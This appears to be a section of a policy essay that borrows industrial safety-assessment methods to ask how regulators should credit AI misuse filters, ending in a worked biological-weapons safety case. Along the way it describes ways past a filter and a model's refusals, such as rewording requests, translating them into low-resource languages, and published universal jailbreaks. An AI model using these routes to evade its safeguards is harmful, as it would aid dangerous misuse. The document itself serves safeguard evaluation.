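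Bridges and Dowell, who helped invent the method, say companies often use it badly. Many take failure probabilities from published lists without checking that their own equipment performs that well. When the calculated risk is too high, some analysts "cook" the numbers by adding favourable assumptions. Bridges and colleagues also think companies use the method far too often. They expected engineers to need it for 1% to 5% of the accident scenarios they identified, but some clients insist on it for every one. So this method can lead to checkbox compliance too. An AI regulator that adopted the formula without the testing and maintenance would get a precise-looking number with little evidence to support it.

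### When two safeguards fail together

Multiplying the probabilities works only if the safeguards fail independently. Two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time appear to give a combined failure rate of 1%. But suppose a fifth of each one's failures come from a shared cause that disables both. If *p* is the failure rate of each safeguard and β is the shared fraction, both fail with a probability of about

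βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.08² = 2.6%

This is more than two and a half times the apparent rate. The error grows as the safeguards improve. If each fails 1% of the time and they still share a fifth of their failures, their apparent combined failure rate is 0.01%, but the true rate is about 0.2%, roughly 20 times as high.

Shared causes of failure are easy to miss. Bridges and colleagues give the example of a water pipe in Houston, Texas, whose electric heating loses power about once a year. The city has freezing weather for about one week in 52, so multiplying the two figures suggests that the pipe will freeze about once in 50 years. But freezing weather causes some of the power cuts, so the pipe will freeze more often than that.

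The problem also comes from how engineers count safety systems. One of the three has seen organisations take one safety system, with two sensors and two valves connected to the same controller, and count it as two. This lowers the calculated risk, although one fault in the controller could disable the whole system.

A filter and the model it protects could share weaknesses for several reasons. Many filters are themselves language models, trained on much the same kinds of text. Anthropic used a language model to write the training examples for its first Constitutional Classifiers, so a way of disguising harmful requests that is missing from those examples might also be missing from the model's refusal training. Ziosi and colleagues report that language models tend to be less safe in languages with little training data. If the filter has the same weakness, an attacker could get past both by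 translating a request into one of those languages.

Rewording can have a similar effect. Suppose a filter misses 2% of plainly worded requests and 20% of reworded ones, while the model behind it fails to refuse 5% and 50%. If half of all requests are reworded, the filter misses 11% overall and the model fails to refuse 27.5%. Multiplying these averages gives a combined rate of about 3%. But multiplying the rates separately for each kind of request gives 0.1% for plain ones and 10% for reworded ones, which averages just over 5%. These numbers are invented, but in the protein study by Quan and colleagues, rewording greatly weakened both the filter and GPT-5's refusals.

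Two safeguards are unlikely to fail in all the same cases, since Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and an external classifier worked better together than either did alone. An assessor should therefore accept that a second safeguard can help, but should not assume that multiplying the two failure rates gives the combined rate.

Under the British guidance, the simplest approach is to give no credit to a proposed safeguard that shares parts with the control system whose failure started the accident. A company that shows "sufficient" independence can claim at most a tenfold reduction. Bridges and colleagues apply a similar rule to people, counting each work team only once per accident, because the same misunderstanding could affect everyone on the team. By analogy, a developer that uses a second copy of its model to check the first shouldn't get full credit for both the model's refusals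 and the copy's checks.

HSL (2016), the laboratory of Britain's workplace safety regulator, warned that the method is "not well suited to complex systems", because too many of their failures depend on one another. A large AI service is surely such a system. But an assessor can often avoid multiplying the model's and filter's failure rates by attacking the two together. If 26 of 1,000 attacks get through, the combined failure rate for those attacks is 2.6%, even if the two safeguards share weaknesses. Plant engineers usually can't test this way, because they would have to cause many tank overflows and count how many led to an explosion.

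### A valve has no opponent

The biggest difference between a relief valve and an AI filter is that people deliberately try to defeat the filter. A valve may fail one time in 100 because of rust or poor maintenance, but the pressure is no more likely to rise on a day when the valve is stuck. Attackers look for the input on which a filter fails. A bypass rate averaged over a list of prompts may therefore be a poor guide to the prompt an attacker eventually uses, even before accounting for repeated attempts.

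Filter failures also spread in a way that valve failures don't. If dirt jams a valve in one plant, valves in other plants still work. But a published jailbreak can defeat the filter for every user of the service at once. Until the company repairs the filter, its probability of failing against anyone who has read about the jailbreak may be nearly 100%, up from a few per cent.

How often attackers try also depends on how good the safeguard is, although the formula treats the two as separate. Suppose a filter's bypass rate rises from 5% to 20%, and news of this triples the number of attackers. Successful attacks then increase twelvefold, although the bypass rate rose only fourfold. A good filter can also reduce the number of attempts, because some attackers will give up or try another company's model.

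These differences matter less when the users are careless, impulsive or unskilled. Most of the users who asked Grok to undress people in photos were not patient opponents, so a sensible measure of protection against them is the share of requests that succeed with no attempt to evade the filter. For a determined group, it makes more sense to measure how much time, skill and access it takes to break the filter, as UK AISI does.

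Measures of effort go out of date as attackers' tools improve, but so do plant assessments. The consultant Jo Fearnley has asked whether chemical companies' early safety assessments would still be valid if someone audited them today. A filter's results will go out of date much sooner than a valve's. But a company can repair a filter for all its users at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, while a plant operator has to replace faulty valves one by one.

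### Giving filters no credit

The strictest of the three possible rules would judge every model as if it had no filter. The best argument for this rule is that a filter leaves the dangerous ability in the model. The rule would also remove the temptation to exaggerate a filter's performance and give developers a strong reason to keep dangerous knowledge out of their models. According to the British guidance, some chemical companies are just as strict about safeguards that share a control system, because it is so difficult to prove that they are independent.

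In AI, Tse and colleagues come close to this position for open-weight models. It makes sense when users can remove the filter, but it is much weaker for a model that runs only on its developer's machines. If regulators gave filters no credit, a company that had spent a year improving its filter would get the same rating as one that had none. To be consistent, they would also have to ignore refusal training, since jailbreaks defeat that too, and they might then block models whose real risk was low. The design-first standards don't support this position either, because they permit guards against dangers that a designer can't remove.

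### Giving credit for having a filter

The safe harbour in Britain's Online Safety Act comes closest to the opposite rule, and China's standard treats input filters similarly. Such rules are cheap and predictable, and can improve the worst services.

Bridges and colleagues make a stronger case for this approach than its reputation suggests. When the same hazard appears at many plants and an established standard specifies suitable safeguards, they advise engineers to follow the standard and skip the calculation. Engineers have seen the dangers of industrial boilers many times, for example, so they would learn little by analysing each new boiler from scratch.

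Matching uploads against known abuse images is a similar case, because a small platform can adopt a proven tool and get a fairly predictable result. Filters against weapons advice are different, because they vary from one company to another and people keep inventing attacks on them. If regulators gave credit for simply having such a filter, one that takes ten minutes to break would count as much as one that takes seven hours.

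### Giving credit for measured performance

UK AISI has done much of the work on the third approach, in which credit depends on test results. Its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* proposes five principles that form a step-by-step plan for testing. Both this document and AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* reason that clear problem definitions and good tests have driven progress elsewhere in machine learning, and should do so for safeguards too. AISI defines misuse safeguards as technical measures that prevent users from getting harmful information or actions from a model. This definition covers refusal training as well as filters, so an assessor can hold both to the same standard.

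UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addresses how to get from a test result to a decision about release, using an example of a safety case for safeguards against misuse. Stelling and colleagues distinguish three common arguments in AI safety cases: that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that it is unlikely to try to cause harm, and that safeguards would prevent harm even if it has the ability. A safety case for a filter relies on the third argument. The developer has to say who might attack the system and what they want, show how much effort it would take to bypass the filter, and explain how quickly it would notice and repair a break. It then has to argue that the remaining risk is below a limit it set beforehand. If any of these steps is missing, even a very low bypass rate doesn't establish that the system is safe enough.

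The strongest reason to prefer this approach is that a developer can earn more credit by improving the filter, monitoring every route to the model or fixing jailbreaks faster, but not by describing its existing safeguards better. The approach also gives assessors a reason to withdraw credit when the results get worse.

But this approach depends on good tests, and Ziosi and colleagues give several reasons for doubt. Attack exercises depend on the testers' skill and regularly miss failures before release. One public competition collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. Safety cases may also work badly for AI, because they suit mature technologies whose risks engineers understand. They can't rule out unknown dangers and may create a false sense of safety.

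The Buncefield accident is an example of an unknown danger in an older industry. Bridges and colleagues think that before the accident, most analysts would have expected overflowing petrol to cause a fire beside the tank. Few would have predicted the series of explosions, which started a fire that engulfed 20 large tanks and burned for five days. A careful analyst could therefore have estimated the failure rates correctly and still recommended too little protection.

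Ziosi and colleagues criticize filters less harshly than they criticize methods that steer a model while it runs, for example by changing its internal activations. They call these steering methods, which also work outside the weights, "brittle" and say they have yet to provide meaningful assurance. Critics of filters could easily mistake this for a judgment about filters. The review's concern about filters is that attacks and changing uses make it hard to keep them matched to real risks, so a filter may block too little or too much. This is a good reason to limit the credit and make it expire, but it doesn't justify refusing credit altogether.

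### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to release a chatbot that could help people make biological weapons. The chatbot runs only on the developer's machines and has refusal training and a filter. With the filter off, testers get past the refusals so reliably that the assessor assumes every serious attempt would succeed.

The assessor expects 20 serious attempts a year, 16 by unskilled people and four by determined groups. It counts a success by an unskilled person as 1 unit of harm and a success by a determined group as 10. The expected harm without the filter is therefore 16 × 1 + 4 × 10 = 56 units a year. Before any testing, the assessor sets the limit for release at 20 units a year.

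The assessor then tests the complete system against two kinds of attacker. Testers imitate unskilled attackers by sending 300 harmful requests, many of them reworded, and six get through. Ten expert teams, standing in for determined groups, each get 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak, and one team succeeds.

| Attackers | Attempts a year | Harm per success | Measured success rate | Rate the assessor uses | Expected harm with filter |
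|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled | 16 | 1 | 2% | 10% | 1.6 |
| Determined | 4 | 10 | 10% | 40% | 16 |
| Total | 20 | | | | 17.6 |

The assessor deliberately uses higher rates than the tests found. For unskilled attackers, it applies another rule from the British guidance, which credits an automatic protection system with at most a tenfold reduction if the system doesn't meet the relevant engineering standard. For determined groups, ten teams are too few to establish a 10% rate, because even if the true rate were 40%, there would be about a 5% chance that no more than one team would succeed.

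With these rates, the filter reduces the expected harm from 56 units to 17.6, so its credit is about 69%. A developer that quoted only the 2% bypass rate would have claimed 98%. The expected harm is slightly below the limit of 20 units. If a second expert team had succeeded, the assessor would have had to use a bypass rate of about 50% for determined groups. The expected harm would then have been nearly 22 units, and the assessor would have refused release.

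The credit lasts 90 days, after which new expert teams have to repeat the test. It ends sooner if the developer changes the model or weakens the filter. Each day, the developer checks that the filter is still on by sending, through every route, harmless messages that should trigger it. Plant engineers use an approximation to decide how often to run such checks. If a safeguard fails unnoticed λ times a year and someone checks it every T years, it is out of action for about λT/2 of the time. With one hidden failure every two years and an annual check, the filter would be off for about a quarter of the time. With a daily check, it would be off for less than 0.1%.

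The assessor also states in advance what will cancel the credit. If anyone demonstrates a universal jailbreak for biology and the developer doesn't block it within three days, the credit falls to zero. UK AISI similarly lists newly discovered ways around safeguards among the outside developments that can change what users get from a model. Without the credit, the expected harm returns to 56 units, so the developer has to stop offering answers to advanced biology questions until it has repaired the filter and passed a new test. If someone steals the weights, repairing the filter won't restore the credit for the stolen copy.

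The least reliable numbers in this calculation are how many determined groups will try and how much harm one could do, because neither comes from a test. If a success by such a group caused 100 units of harm instead of 10, the filter's credit would fall only slightly, from 69% to 61%, but the expected harm with the filter on would be about 162 units, eight times the limit. A regulator should settle these assumptions before it sees the test results, so that neither side can change them afterwards to get the result it wants, and publish them so that others can object.

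Under this calculation, the developer also has a reason to make the model itself safer. Suppose it removes enough dangerous knowledge from the training data to cut the harm from each success by two-thirds. The expected harm without any filter would then be about 19 units, and the developer could keep the whole service running even if it lost all credit for the filter.
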